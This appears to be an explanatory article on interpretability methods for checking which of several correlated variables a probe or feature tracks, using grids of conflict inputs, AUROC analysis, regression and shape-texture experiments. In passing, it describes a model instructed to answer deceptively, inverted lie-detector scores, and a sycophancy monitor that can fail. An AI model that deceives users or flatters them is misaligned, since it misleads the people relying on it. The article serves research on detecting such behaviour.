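# Testing which of several correlated variables a probe or feature tracks

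## Why high accuracy does not show which variable a probe tracks

Researchers often want to know whether a neural network represents some property of its input, such as whether a passage is computer code or whether a request is harmful. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the numbers the network computes internally. High accuracy is often not enough to conclude that the probe has found the network's representation of that property, because properties of real data tend to be correlated. Harmful requests, for example, tend to have a certain tone and length, and a probe can score perfectly by detecting the tone. To find out which of several correlated variables a probe tracks, researchers have to find or create inputs in which those variables don't occur together.

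### Activations, probes and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. If the input is text, each layer computes one activation for each position in the text. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream, and researchers often take activations from there.

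A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b to give a score s = w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. Training picks the w and b that best separate the labelled examples. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an input's activation lies.

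A feature is a direction or a single unit in the network whose activity researchers take to represent some property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, uses a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must both predict a concept and causally affect the concept's presence or expression. The looser definition is more useful here because the question is whether a feature deserves its label.

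Probes need labels, so they find only what someone already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns features without labels. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's learned direction and adds the results to reconstruct the activation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, and the second penalty keeps the list sparse. The features have no names, so people or language models look at the inputs that activate a feature most and guess what they have in common, which may well be several things. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) criticises researchers using either method for usually judging features one at a time, as if the concepts were independent of one another.

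Besides accuracy, the usual measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe for code gives three code samples scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two prose samples scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The code sample scores higher in five of the six possible code-prose pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in reverse.

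### One training set, two classifiers

Suppose a classifier is meant to tell code from prose, but every code sample in its training set is in Spanish and every prose sample is in English. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a language model fine-tuned on such data sorted samples by language.

Code and language are the candidate variables here, the properties of the input that the classifier might be following. Code is the intended one. Language is a confounder: a candidate variable other than the intended one that goes with the label in the training data. (The post's own word for such properties is "features", but they belong to the text and not to the network, so "variables" is the safer word.)

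Language (Spanish or English) and text type (code or prose) can be combined in four ways, which form a table with four cells. The training data fill only the cells for Spanish code and English prose, leaving those for Spanish prose and English code empty. A dataset that fills all four cells is a four-cell grid.

The two candidate variables, whether a passage is code and whether it is in Spanish, predict the same label on Spanish code and English prose (aligned inputs) and opposite labels on Spanish prose and English code (conflict inputs). A perfect classifier of code and a perfect classifier of Spanish would both correctly label 500 passages of Spanish code and 500 of English prose, but they would disagree on even one page of Spanish prose. On conflict inputs alone, the Spanish classifier ranks all the Spanish prose above all the English code, so its AUROC for code drops from 1 to 0.

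Filling the two empty cells shows only whether the probe tracks language or code. A classifier that counted brackets and semicolons would do well in all four cells, since they go with code in either language. Researchers have to think of a candidate variable before they can test it with a grid.

Two variables can also be correlated by accident in real datasets. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer will be correct. A natural dataset mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The model gets the easy questions right and the recent ones wrong, so "correct" and "older than the cutoff" become nearly the same label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a correctness classifier trained on such a dataset is in effect a cutoff classifier.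 The study therefore adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, and trains the probe only on older questions, where the cutoff can't help it. It also compares each probe with a simple classifier that sees only surface features of the question, such as its year, domain, length and keywords. If the probe does no better, it gives no evidence of anything beyond the wording of the prompt.

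*Beyond Decodability* (2026) considers a probe for grammatical category that may instead be tracking word identity. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe that only memorized each word's usual category would seem to detect grammatical category. This confounder is harder to rule out than some others because ordinary text contains few conflict inputs, such as verbs that are usually nouns.

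### A held-out split has the same empty cells

Machine learning researchers usually guard against memorisation with a held-out split: they set part of the data aside before training and measure accuracy only on that part. Probes need this check because they can easily memorise their training data. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on an image network's activations, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, because an activation contains so many numbers that many directions can separate a hundred examples. Average accuracy on new images was 81%, which is a better measure of how well the probes classify.

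If a dataset of 1,000 passages contains only Spanish code and English prose, a random test set of 200 will too, and a classifier of code and a classifier of Spanish will both score 200 out of 200 on it. Repeating the split or collecting ten times as much data from the same source does not help, because every new passage will also be either Spanish code or English prose. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. Three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by the object's location in the frame. A standard fully connected network learned the location rule. All three rules also work on test pictures from the same source, so telling them apart takes out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or combine properties differently than the training data. For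 example, randomising the size of the objects makes the pixel-count rule fail.

Most correlations in real data are imperfect, so an ordinary test set usually contains a few conflict inputs, but these give only a little evidence about which variable a probe tracks. If 90% of the passages are aligned, the classifier of Spanish scores 90%, and a classifier of code with an ordinary error rate might score the same. A probe can also weigh both variables and still rank every positive example above every negative one. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a short algebraic example.

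Klein also tested this with 70 linear readouts that distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses' using the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On held-out biographies with the same proportions, 65 of the 70 readouts were statistically equivalent to the best one, whose AUROC was 0.998. A language model then rewrote biographies to change only the person's gender. Despite their equivalent held-out performance, the 65 readouts differed more than fourfold in how strongly they responded to gender, with average score shifts ranging from 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Such rewrites can change more than gender, but a pair of language-model judges accepted 93% of the edits, and swapping neutral words for synonyms moved the scores very little.

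Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurate probes for their 148 objects could be when trained without any examples of their targets. For horses, they first trained an ordinary horse probe and collected images without horses that it wrongly marked as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate those false alarms from other images without horses. Probes built this way averaged 74% accuracy on the real task, against 81% for the ordinary ones, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's success comes from spurious correlations. That conclusion may be a bit strong, because the first probe picked the false alarms, and the second may inherit some of its accuracy from that selection. The result still shows that probes can average 74% accuracy without any examples of their targets in their own training sets.

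### Contained, tracked, used

Claims about probes often conflate what information the activations contain, what a given probe or feature tracks, and what the network uses. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Activations contain a variable if some readout can recover it from them. This is a weak claim, even when the readout is linear. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a world with two hidden coordinates, scrambled the coordinates through a fixed random map and passed the result through a small network. A linear readout recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once its layers were about 100 units wide. Two smooth coordinates are an easy target, so this result does not imply that a linear probe could recover whether a text is sarcastic from a random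 network. Still, a good linear readout alone does not show that training gave the variable any special place in the network. A poor readout does not show that the information is missing either, since the network may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a well-known check on such claims, the control task. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly labelled inputs. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the new probe's accuracy on the random labels. Random labels show whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise arbitrary labels, but not which of several correlated variables it tracks. In the invented case, a probe that follows Spanish would be exactly as selective as one that follows code. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely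 encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion when variables are correlated.

A probe tracks a variable if its output changes when that variable changes and everything else stays fixed. Which variable it tracks depends on its training data. A language model's activations very likely contain both the language of a passage and whether it is code, since the model needs both to predict the next word. Two probes on the same activations can therefore track different variables, and a single probe can track a blend. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review, notes that probes detect correlations. A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the concept, or that the activations the probe relies on play any part in how the network handles it. The review recommends treating probe results as hypotheses and testing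 probes on out-of-distribution data that vary along the dimensions that matter for the task.

A network uses a variable if its behaviour depends on that variable. To test this, researchers need an intervention, which means changing the activations directly during a forward pass (one run of the network on an input) and measuring what changes downstream. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined an existing truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to rank the features in the activations twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features from this shared set flipped 13% to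 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, so the probe-only features had some effect on the model. They changed the probe's own score more than the shared features did. In a repeat over five random seeds, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 10.5% of answers and probe-only features 5.9%. Even so, much of what this probe responded to had little effect on the model's answer.

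Which question matters depends on what the probe is for. A probe that flags dangerous inputs does not have to identify a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a merely correlated signal may be enough if the correlation also holds where the probe will be used. The training data alone cannot show whether it will. The LessWrong post gives the hypothetical example of a classifier for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, trained on conversations in which the model is sycophantic exactly when it realises that the user is seeking validation. The classifier may learn to recognise those users instead of sycophancy, and it would then miss sycophancy towards anyone else. It would fail because it tracks the wrong variable, whether or not the model uses that variable.

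Tests that separate correlated variables differ mainly in how they supply the combinations missing from the original data. Some use images in which two cues disagree, such as the shape of one object and the texture of another. Others build a known correlation into synthetic text and test on the missing combinations, or rewrite existing prompts so that format and purpose vary separately. Editing a single text can produce a counterfactual input, in which one variable changes and the others stay the same as far as possible. Interventions change the activations instead of the input, and only they directly test whether the model uses a variable.

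## What separating the variables can establish in principle

Once a dataset includes some conflict inputs, what they establish depends on how many there are and on which number researchers calculate from them.

### How many conflict inputs are enough

Suppose a test set for the code classifier has 1,000 passages, of which 950 are aligned (Spanish code or English prose) and 50 are in conflict (English code or Spanish prose). A probe that follows only language scores 95%. A probe that gets all the aligned passages and 40 of the 50 conflict passages right scores 99%. The two accuracies differ by only four points, but on the conflict passages alone the first probe scores 0% and the second 80%.

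Fifty passages is a small sample, however. If 40 of 50 go with code, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If 8 of 10 go with code, it runs from 49% to 94%, which includes 50%. With 160 of 200, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many conflict inputs, and if only one natural passage in twenty is in conflict, finding 200 of them means labelling about 4,000 passages. Constructing them usually takes less work. The intervals also assume independent passages, so fifty variations on five templates provide less evidence than fifty passages from fifty sources.

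An 80% rate also doesn't show how the probe arrives at its labels. The labels might depend slightly more on code than on language in every passage, with enough noise to reverse one label in five. Or they might track code reliably in most programming languages and fail to in one. To learn more, researchers need the probe's scores.

### The score as a sum of four parts

Let a be +1 if a passage is code and −1 if it is prose, and let b be +1 if it is in Spanish and −1 if it is in English. The probe's score can then be written as

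s = αa + βb + γab + c + noise.

Here α is the weight of code in the score and β is the weight of language. The interaction γ measures how far the effect of code depends on the language, c is a constant, and the noise is everything else that makes passages in the same cell score differently. The equation puts no restriction on the average scores, because the four numbers c, α, β and γ can reproduce any averages for the four cells. Variables left out of the equation can still distort the weights and the interaction. For example, if the English code happens to be longer than the rest, some of the effect of length will end up in α, β and γ.

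The last two columns of the table give the average scores of two invented probes, both with γ and c equal to zero.

| Cell | a | b | Average score | α = 1, β = 3 | α = 3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code (aligned) | +1 | +1 | α + β + γ + c | 4 | 4 |
| English prose (aligned) | −1 | −1 | −α − β + γ + c | −4 | −4 |
| English code (conflict) | +1 | −1 | α − β − γ + c | −2 | 2 |
| Spanish prose (conflict) | −1 | +1 | −α + β − γ + c | 2 | −2 |

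The two probes have identical scores on aligned inputs. Those inputs determine only α + β, which is half the gap between the two aligned cells, and c + γ, which is their midpoint. Conflict inputs alone determine only α − β, which is half their gap, and c − γ, which is their midpoint. All four cells together determine α, β, γ and c. For the probe in the fifth column, half the aligned gap is 4 and half the conflict gap is −2, so α = (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and β = (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

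### What the AUROC on conflict inputs leaves out

Researchers often report only the AUROC on conflict inputs, which depends on α − β and the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both cells, the AUROC is Φ(2(α − β)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With α = 1, β = 3 and σ = 0.5, the probe's score averages −2 on English code and 2 on Spanish prose, so its AUROC for code on these conflict inputs is practically 0. Among Spanish passages alone, code averages 4 and prose averages 2, and the AUROC is 0.998. Code still contributes to the score, but the larger effect of language outweighs it on conflict inputs. An inverted AUROC, which some lie detectors also produce, shows that β is larger than α, but α need not be zero. A probe with α = β = 2 would have an AUROC of 0.5 on conflict inputs, the same as chance, even though it responds strongly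 to both variables.

A high AUROC can mislead in the other direction. With α = 3, β = 2 and the same noise (σ = 0.5), the conflict AUROC is again about 0.998, which suggests that the probe detects only code. But switching a passage from English to Spanish raises its score by 4, while switching it from prose to code raises it by 6. With the same weights and σ = 2, the AUROC would be only 0.76. The AUROC therefore depends on both how much the probe favours code over language and how noisy it is. The four average scores, together with the spread inside each cell, are more informative.

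The interaction γ causes a different problem by shifting the threshold. The best cut-off between the two aligned cells is their midpoint, c + γ, and the best cut-off between the two conflict cells is c − γ, so they differ by 2γ. With α = 3, β = 2 and σ = 0.5 as before, c = 0 and γ = 1.5, the aligned cells average 6.5 and −3.5, which puts the threshold at 1.5. English code averages −0.5 and Spanish prose −2.5. Both fall below the threshold, so the probe classifies nearly every conflict passage as prose and its accuracy there is 50%. The AUROC within the conflict cells is still 0.998 because it depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy is the relevant measure for a user who needs a yes-or-no answer. If the order is good but the accuracy is bad, a new threshold may fix the problem. In this example, a cut-off at −1.5 would classify about 98% of the conflict passages correctly and practically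 all of the aligned ones.

### When the other variable never varied in training

A variable can cause problems for a probe even when it isn't correlated with the label. In 2024 the researcher Sam Marks described how a probe might go wrong because of a variable that was constant throughout its training data. The argument concerns "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

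Suppose researchers train a probe for positive sentiment on film reviews and then use it on product reviews. Let a be "positive" and b be "about a product". In training, b is always false, so "a XOR b" is true exactly when a is true. If the activations contain a direction for a and another for a XOR b, both fit the training labels perfectly, and a linear probe will normally put some weight on each. On product reviews, b is always true, so a XOR b is true exactly when a is false. The two directions now have opposite effects on the probe's score. If the effects are equally strong, they cancel and the probe drops to chance, even though the probe and the sentiment direction are unchanged.

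In the score equation αa + βb + γab + c, with a and b coded as ±1, a XOR b corresponds to −ab, so γ controls how much the score depends on the XOR. If b is always −1 in training, the score reduces to (α − γ)a + c − β. Of α and γ, the training data therefore determine only the difference α − γ. A probe with α = 1 and γ = −1 scores 2a plus a constant in training, but when b becomes +1 the coefficient on a is α + γ = 0, and the score no longer depends on a.

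This matters mainly if language models have directions for XORs of features. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that they often do. Marks thought this very unlikely and ran experiments to refute it. The main experiment used true and false statements about the locations of cities. Half of them began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Marks took activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop and trained a linear probe for "starts with Alice XOR contains not", a combination of no obvious use to the model. The probe was almost perfectly accurate on held-out statements, as were probes for the other XORs that Marks tried.

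The baseline for a linear probe on the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is 75%, because a probe for their OR gives the right answer in three of the four cells. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still read off "Alice" and "not" separately but did no better than that baseline on their XOR. The XOR directions therefore seem to come from training and not just from the network being large and random. The finding may not be universal, though. Another researcher, using a different model and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, tentatively reported accuracies of at most 75%.

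Linear probes can keep working when something changes between training and use, contrary to what the full argument predicts. Marks's own probe for true statements, trained on those starting with "Alice:", worked well on those starting with "Bob:". Shah replied that derived features such as XORs are weaker than basic ones, meaning that activations vary less along their directions. Suppose the XOR direction is half as strong as the direction for a, and the probe's weights are proportional to the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. The XOR then contributes a quarter as much as a (half the activation times half the weight). The score is 1.25a in training and 0.75a when b flips. The signal shrinks by 40%, but if there is little noise, the probe still classifies every input correctly.

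Marks's data partly fit this reply. "Alice" and "not" appeared among the three directions in which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. It is less clear why derived features should be weaker. Shah thought that models might devote less capacity to features that help less with prediction, or that XORs arise as side effects of other computation and fade as more variables enter them. Marks accepted that weaker XORs would reduce the problem but thought some of it would remain.

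Balancing the known confounders is therefore not quite enough for a test. A grid that crosses code with language but contains only short passages cannot show how the probe or feature behaves on long ones, even if length had no correlation with the label.

### Adjusting for correlation without new inputs

Researchers can't always make the inputs they need. For example, nobody can edit a brain scan so that only the patient's age changes. Researchers can instead use regression to separate the variables in existing data. Regression measures how much one variable explains beyond what the others can.

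The Encoding Probe from *Beyond Decodability* separates correlated variables by predicting the activations from a set of variables together, whereas a standard probe predicts a variable from the activations. The researchers then remove one group of variables, refit the regression, and measure how much the unexplained share of the variance rises. If removing grammatical categories doesn't raise that share while word identity remains in the regression, the categories explain nothing beyond what word identity explains.

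Ordinary probes recovered the speaker's identity from wav2vec2, a speech model, with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. The Encoding Probe instead suggested that phonetics matters more to the base model, because removing the phonetic variables raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did, at every layer. In the upper layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained and removing phonetics hardly mattered, yet an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers with better than chance accuracy.

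A second experiment separated syntax from vocabulary in wav2vec2 and the text model BERT. Vocabulary contributed more, but removing the syntactic variables increased the error even when the lexical ones stayed in. The study concludes that word identity can't account for all the syntactic information. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the lexical variables were 100-dimensional word vectors, not the words themselves. The syntactic variables may capture information about a word that the vectors miss. The number of dimensions in a group of variables also affects how much the group contributes. Compressing the word vectors to 25 dimensions cut their contribution to about 57% of its original size.

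Removing a variable and measuring the loss credits that variable only with what it explains alone, so whatever two correlated variables explain jointly is credited to neither. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding unwanted shortcuts in medical image networks that assigns this shared part to one of the variables. The method looks for the weighted combination of variables (including the label) that varies most closely with some direction in the activations, subtracts that pattern, and repeats. Within each combination, it ranks the variables by weight and assigns the explained variance in that order, so the strongest variable is credited with everything it shares with weaker ones. It also reports the share of variance that no listed variable explains, which can reveal that the list is incomplete.

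Rane and colleagues tested this on a network for diagnosing skin cancer. They pasted a microscope-lens artefact into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images, producing ten networks that relied on the artefact to different degrees. Across these networks, ICON's estimate of the artefact's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then audited the network trained without the artefact, using images in which the artefact and melanoma were correlated at between 0.30 and 0.94. The correct importance for this network was zero. ICON's estimate stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe's estimate rose to as much as 12% only because the audit images had changed.

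A network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. An audit with ICON attributed its output mainly to the participant's sex. Retraining the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced its accuracy to 53.3%. Changing how the two variables were combined in the data therefore gave good support for ICON's attribution.

In the skin-cancer audits the correlated artefact was irrelevant, so a rule that favours the stronger variable was bound to do well. If a network relied on two correlated variables, the same rule would understate the weaker one. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't determine how to divide shared variance, and that their rule is a convention chosen to reduce false alarms. The opposite convention, which counts only unique contributions, can make an important variable appear to contribute almost nothing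 when correlations are strong. Both methods are observational, and according to both studies, the results need not describe causes.

Regression also becomes less precise as the correlation grows. If two variables have correlation r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 1.3 at r = 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9, about 10 at 0.95, and about 50 at 0.99. For two balanced yes-or-no variables, r is the share of aligned inputs minus the share of conflict inputs. The test set with 950 aligned passages has r = 0.9, so its 1,000 passages give estimates of α and β about as precise as 190 passages spread evenly over the four cells would. At r = 0.95, only 25 of 1,000 inputs are conflict inputs, and the set is equivalent to about 97 evenly spread passages. Regression can only use the conflict inputs already in the data, so at r = 1, where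 there are none, the factor is infinite and regression can't separate the two weights.

### Variables tied by arithmetic

Some combinations are missing because they are impossible. For example, a network unit may seem to respond to the number of dots in a picture. The dots' total area equals their number times their mean area, so none of the three can change alone. A regression on the logarithms of all three therefore has no unique solution, as DeWind and Brannon (2016) explain in *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*. More data wouldn't help, because any two of the variables would still determine the third.

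Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, used several sets of pictures to try to separate number from correlated variables such as total area. They trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and then showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots. In the standard set, the average dot size stayed the same, so the total area grew with the number. In a second set, the total area and density stayed constant, so the dots shrank as their number grew. A third set used various shapes and kept the convex hull (the smallest convex outline around all the items) constant. A unit that followed total area would respond to number in the standard set but not in the second. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but did not differ significantly between the sets, either overall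 or in how it varied with number. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria.

The second half of that criterion is its weak point. A unit can pass because the kind of picture has no effect on it, or because there are too few pictures to detect the effect, and this test used only seven for each combination of number and set. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more pictures. At 20 per combination, only about 2% of units passed, and at 80 none did. With the original seven, 12.8% of the units in a network with random weights passed, more than in the trained one. They took their result as a sign that the test produces false positives. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, also found number tuning in a network whose weights they had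 shuffled, but took it as a sign that a sense of number can arise without learning.

Zhang and Wu go further than their result supports when they regard the original claim as refuted. With enough pictures, even a trivial effect of dot shape becomes significant, so a unit that responded strongly to number and very slightly to shape would fail. But a large sample doesn't make failure inevitable. In a network they trained to count dots, about 60% of units still passed at 100 pictures per combination. That network counted correctly 95.6% of the time on new pictures of the same kinds, but only 64.2% of the time when the dots varied 50% more in size. Significance tests are a poor fit for the question, and it would be better to estimate the sizes of the effects of number and the other variables, as with α and β.

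Even a good estimate from these picture sets would not rule out some candidate variables, such as the dots' total perimeter, which rises with their number in both sets. If all the dots in a picture are equal circles, going from 4 dots to 16 quadruples the total perimeter in the standard set and doubles it in the set with constant total area.

In *Modeling the approximate number system* (2015), Nicholas DeWind and colleagues published a more systematic design, which replaces the correlated variables with two that can vary independently of number. "Size" is the total area multiplied by the mean dot area, and "spacing" is the area over which the dots spread multiplied by the area available per dot. On a logarithmic scale, number, size and spacing are at right angles to one another, so researchers can make pictures with any combination of the three within the range they choose. In the 2015 pictures,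 number correlated at 0.44 with total area and −0.44 with mean dot area, but had almost no correlation with size or spacing.

This makes the regression solvable, but "changing number alone" now has a special meaning. In the earlier example, 16 dots with a mean area of 4 have a total area of 64 and therefore a size of 256. Doubling the number while keeping the size at 256 raises the total area to about 90.5 and lowers the mean dot area to about 2.8, each by a factor of √2. The design splits the unavoidable change evenly between the two areas, so it does not isolate number from area.

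A positive weight for number is not enough to show that a unit tracks number. The logarithm of total area is half the logarithm of number plus half the logarithm of size, so a unit that tracked only total area would have equal positive weights on number and size. Researchers can instead treat the three fitted weights as a direction and find the variable whose direction is closest. Total area is 45 degrees from number, but total perimeter is only about 18 degrees away, so perimeter is much harder to rule out.

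*The Neural Basis of the Number Sense* (DeWind, 2014), a doctoral dissertation on the same method, compared number with other visual features as explanations of how 20 people judged which of two pictures had more dots. Number was the closest single explanation for 18 of them, but no single feature fully explained anyone's choices. Removing the correlations from the pictures doesn't remove the influence of the other features. *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation* (Gebuis and Reynvoet, 2012) used pictures in which no single visual property was informative about number and found that these properties still affected people's estimates.

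Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, had 40 people and 144 neural networks judge which of two pictures had more dots. The networks first learned to model the pictures without labels, and a linear classifier then learned to make the judgment from their activations. After one pass through the pictures, the direction of the classifier's choices was 11.7 degrees from total perimeter and 15.6 from number, so the choices followed perimeter more closely even though the classifier was trained to compare number. After 200 passes, the direction was 4.5 degrees from number and 16.0 from perimeter. For the human participants, the angles were 10.8 degrees from number and 18.4 from perimeter. The classifiers trained on the later networks were closer to number than to any other feature tested, but size and spacing still had small,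 statistically significant effects on their choices.

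## Images in which shape and texture disagree

A photograph of a cat usually shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network could recognise cats by either. Ordinary photographs contain almost no conflict inputs for these two variables, because hardly anything has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Since 2018 researchers have made such images artificially, and these are now the standard test of whether an image network relies on shape or texture. The results depend heavily on how researchers make the images and count the answers.

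### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to make images whose shape and texture conflict. Style transfer adjusts an image until its representation in a neural network matches the layout of one source image and the overall statistics of another. The shape sources were 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. The texture sources were 48 images, three per category, which typically showed skin or fur for animals and many copies of the object side by side for man-made objects. Combining these sources gave 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.

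The study tested four convolutional networks dating from 2012 to 2015, which process images through filters that each cover a small patch. All four had been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and they classified every source image correctly. A wrong answer on a conflict image therefore couldn't be explained by the network's failure to recognise a source image on its own.

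Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, which remove texture. The networks did much worse than people on these, but the missing texture may not have been the cause, because networks often fail on any kind of image that differs from their training data. The study relied on conflict images because they look more like photographs.

The usual summary of the answers is the shape bias:

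shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Shape bias is the number of images for which the network's answer matches the shape, divided by the number for which it matches either the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither are excluded. If a network names the shape of 120 images out of 1,000, the texture of 480 and something else for the other 400, its shape bias is 120/600, or 20%.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

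To test whether a convolutional network could learn to classify images by shape, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer predicted the label, while shape mostly still did. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. The training and test images were stylized with different style-transfer methods, so the network can't simply have learned one method's artifacts.

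They also checked that classifying the stylized images required more than local texture. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested it on stylized images, the figure was 10.0%. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are therefore a bit like the dataset of Spanish code and English prose, because a classifier can do fairly well using the unintended variable, in this case local texture.

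### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for such networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, since the "shape" and the "texture" then differ only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter.

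Much of the preference for texture seems to come from how researchers prepare the training photographs. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph, and a crop that small may show plenty of fur but no recognisable outline. Cropping only from the centre raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Separately, Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours, added blur and noise, made every crop cover at least 64% of the image, applied the distortions more often and trained for longer. Together these changes raised the shape bias to 62.2% without any stylized images, though accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Architecture mattered less, as replacing convolution with attention (the core operation in transformers) left the shape bias at about 20%.

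A network that classifies images by texture may still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two networks trained on centre crops and trained linear probes on their activations to classify the shape or texture of conflict images. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the shape probe was 77.9% accurate and the texture probe 65.6%, where chance is 6.25%. Yet AlexNet's own classifications matched the shape in only 19.3% of the conflict images. In ResNet-50, the probes reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture just before the final pooling step. In both networks, shape was harder to decode from later layers.

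The activations therefore contain much more information about shape than the answers reflect. The evidence for this is fairly good because the probes learned from conflict images, where texture is a poor predictor of shape.

### Texture in the background, shape in the texture

In the 2018 conflict images, the texture covers the whole picture, but the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, made the background white and kept the texture only on the object. The shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3% without retraining. The model still named either the shape or the texture for about 66% of the images, so the increase came from answers moving from texture to shape.

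A white background also makes the outline stand out, so the mask both strengthens the shape and weakens the texture. When Wolff and Wolff put the masked object in front of a landscape instead, the shape bias was 55.2%. On a white background, shrinking the object to half its size raised the shape bias to 87.7%. Their explanation is that the amount of texture depends on the object's area, which shrinks faster than the length of its outline.

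They also trained a smaller network on synthetic patterns and found that its preference depended on the number of pixels in each cue. When they controlled for that number, the network showed no general preference for shape, texture or colour.

These results make the 50% mark on the shape-bias scale hard to interpret, because there is no obviously correct amount of texture for a conflict image, and the same network can fall on either side of 50% depending on how much texture the researchers include. The shape and texture weights in the score equation depend on both the network and the set of images. The difference between people and networks is harder to attribute to the choice of texture level, because both judged the same pictures.

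Style transfer also doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. A "bottle texture" made from a picture of many bottles still contains the outlines of bottles. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred texture can include colour and pieces of contour, so a "texture" answer may depend on colour or contour. They also suspect that the human results lean towards shape, because the 16 buttons that participants clicked showed silhouettes of the objects.

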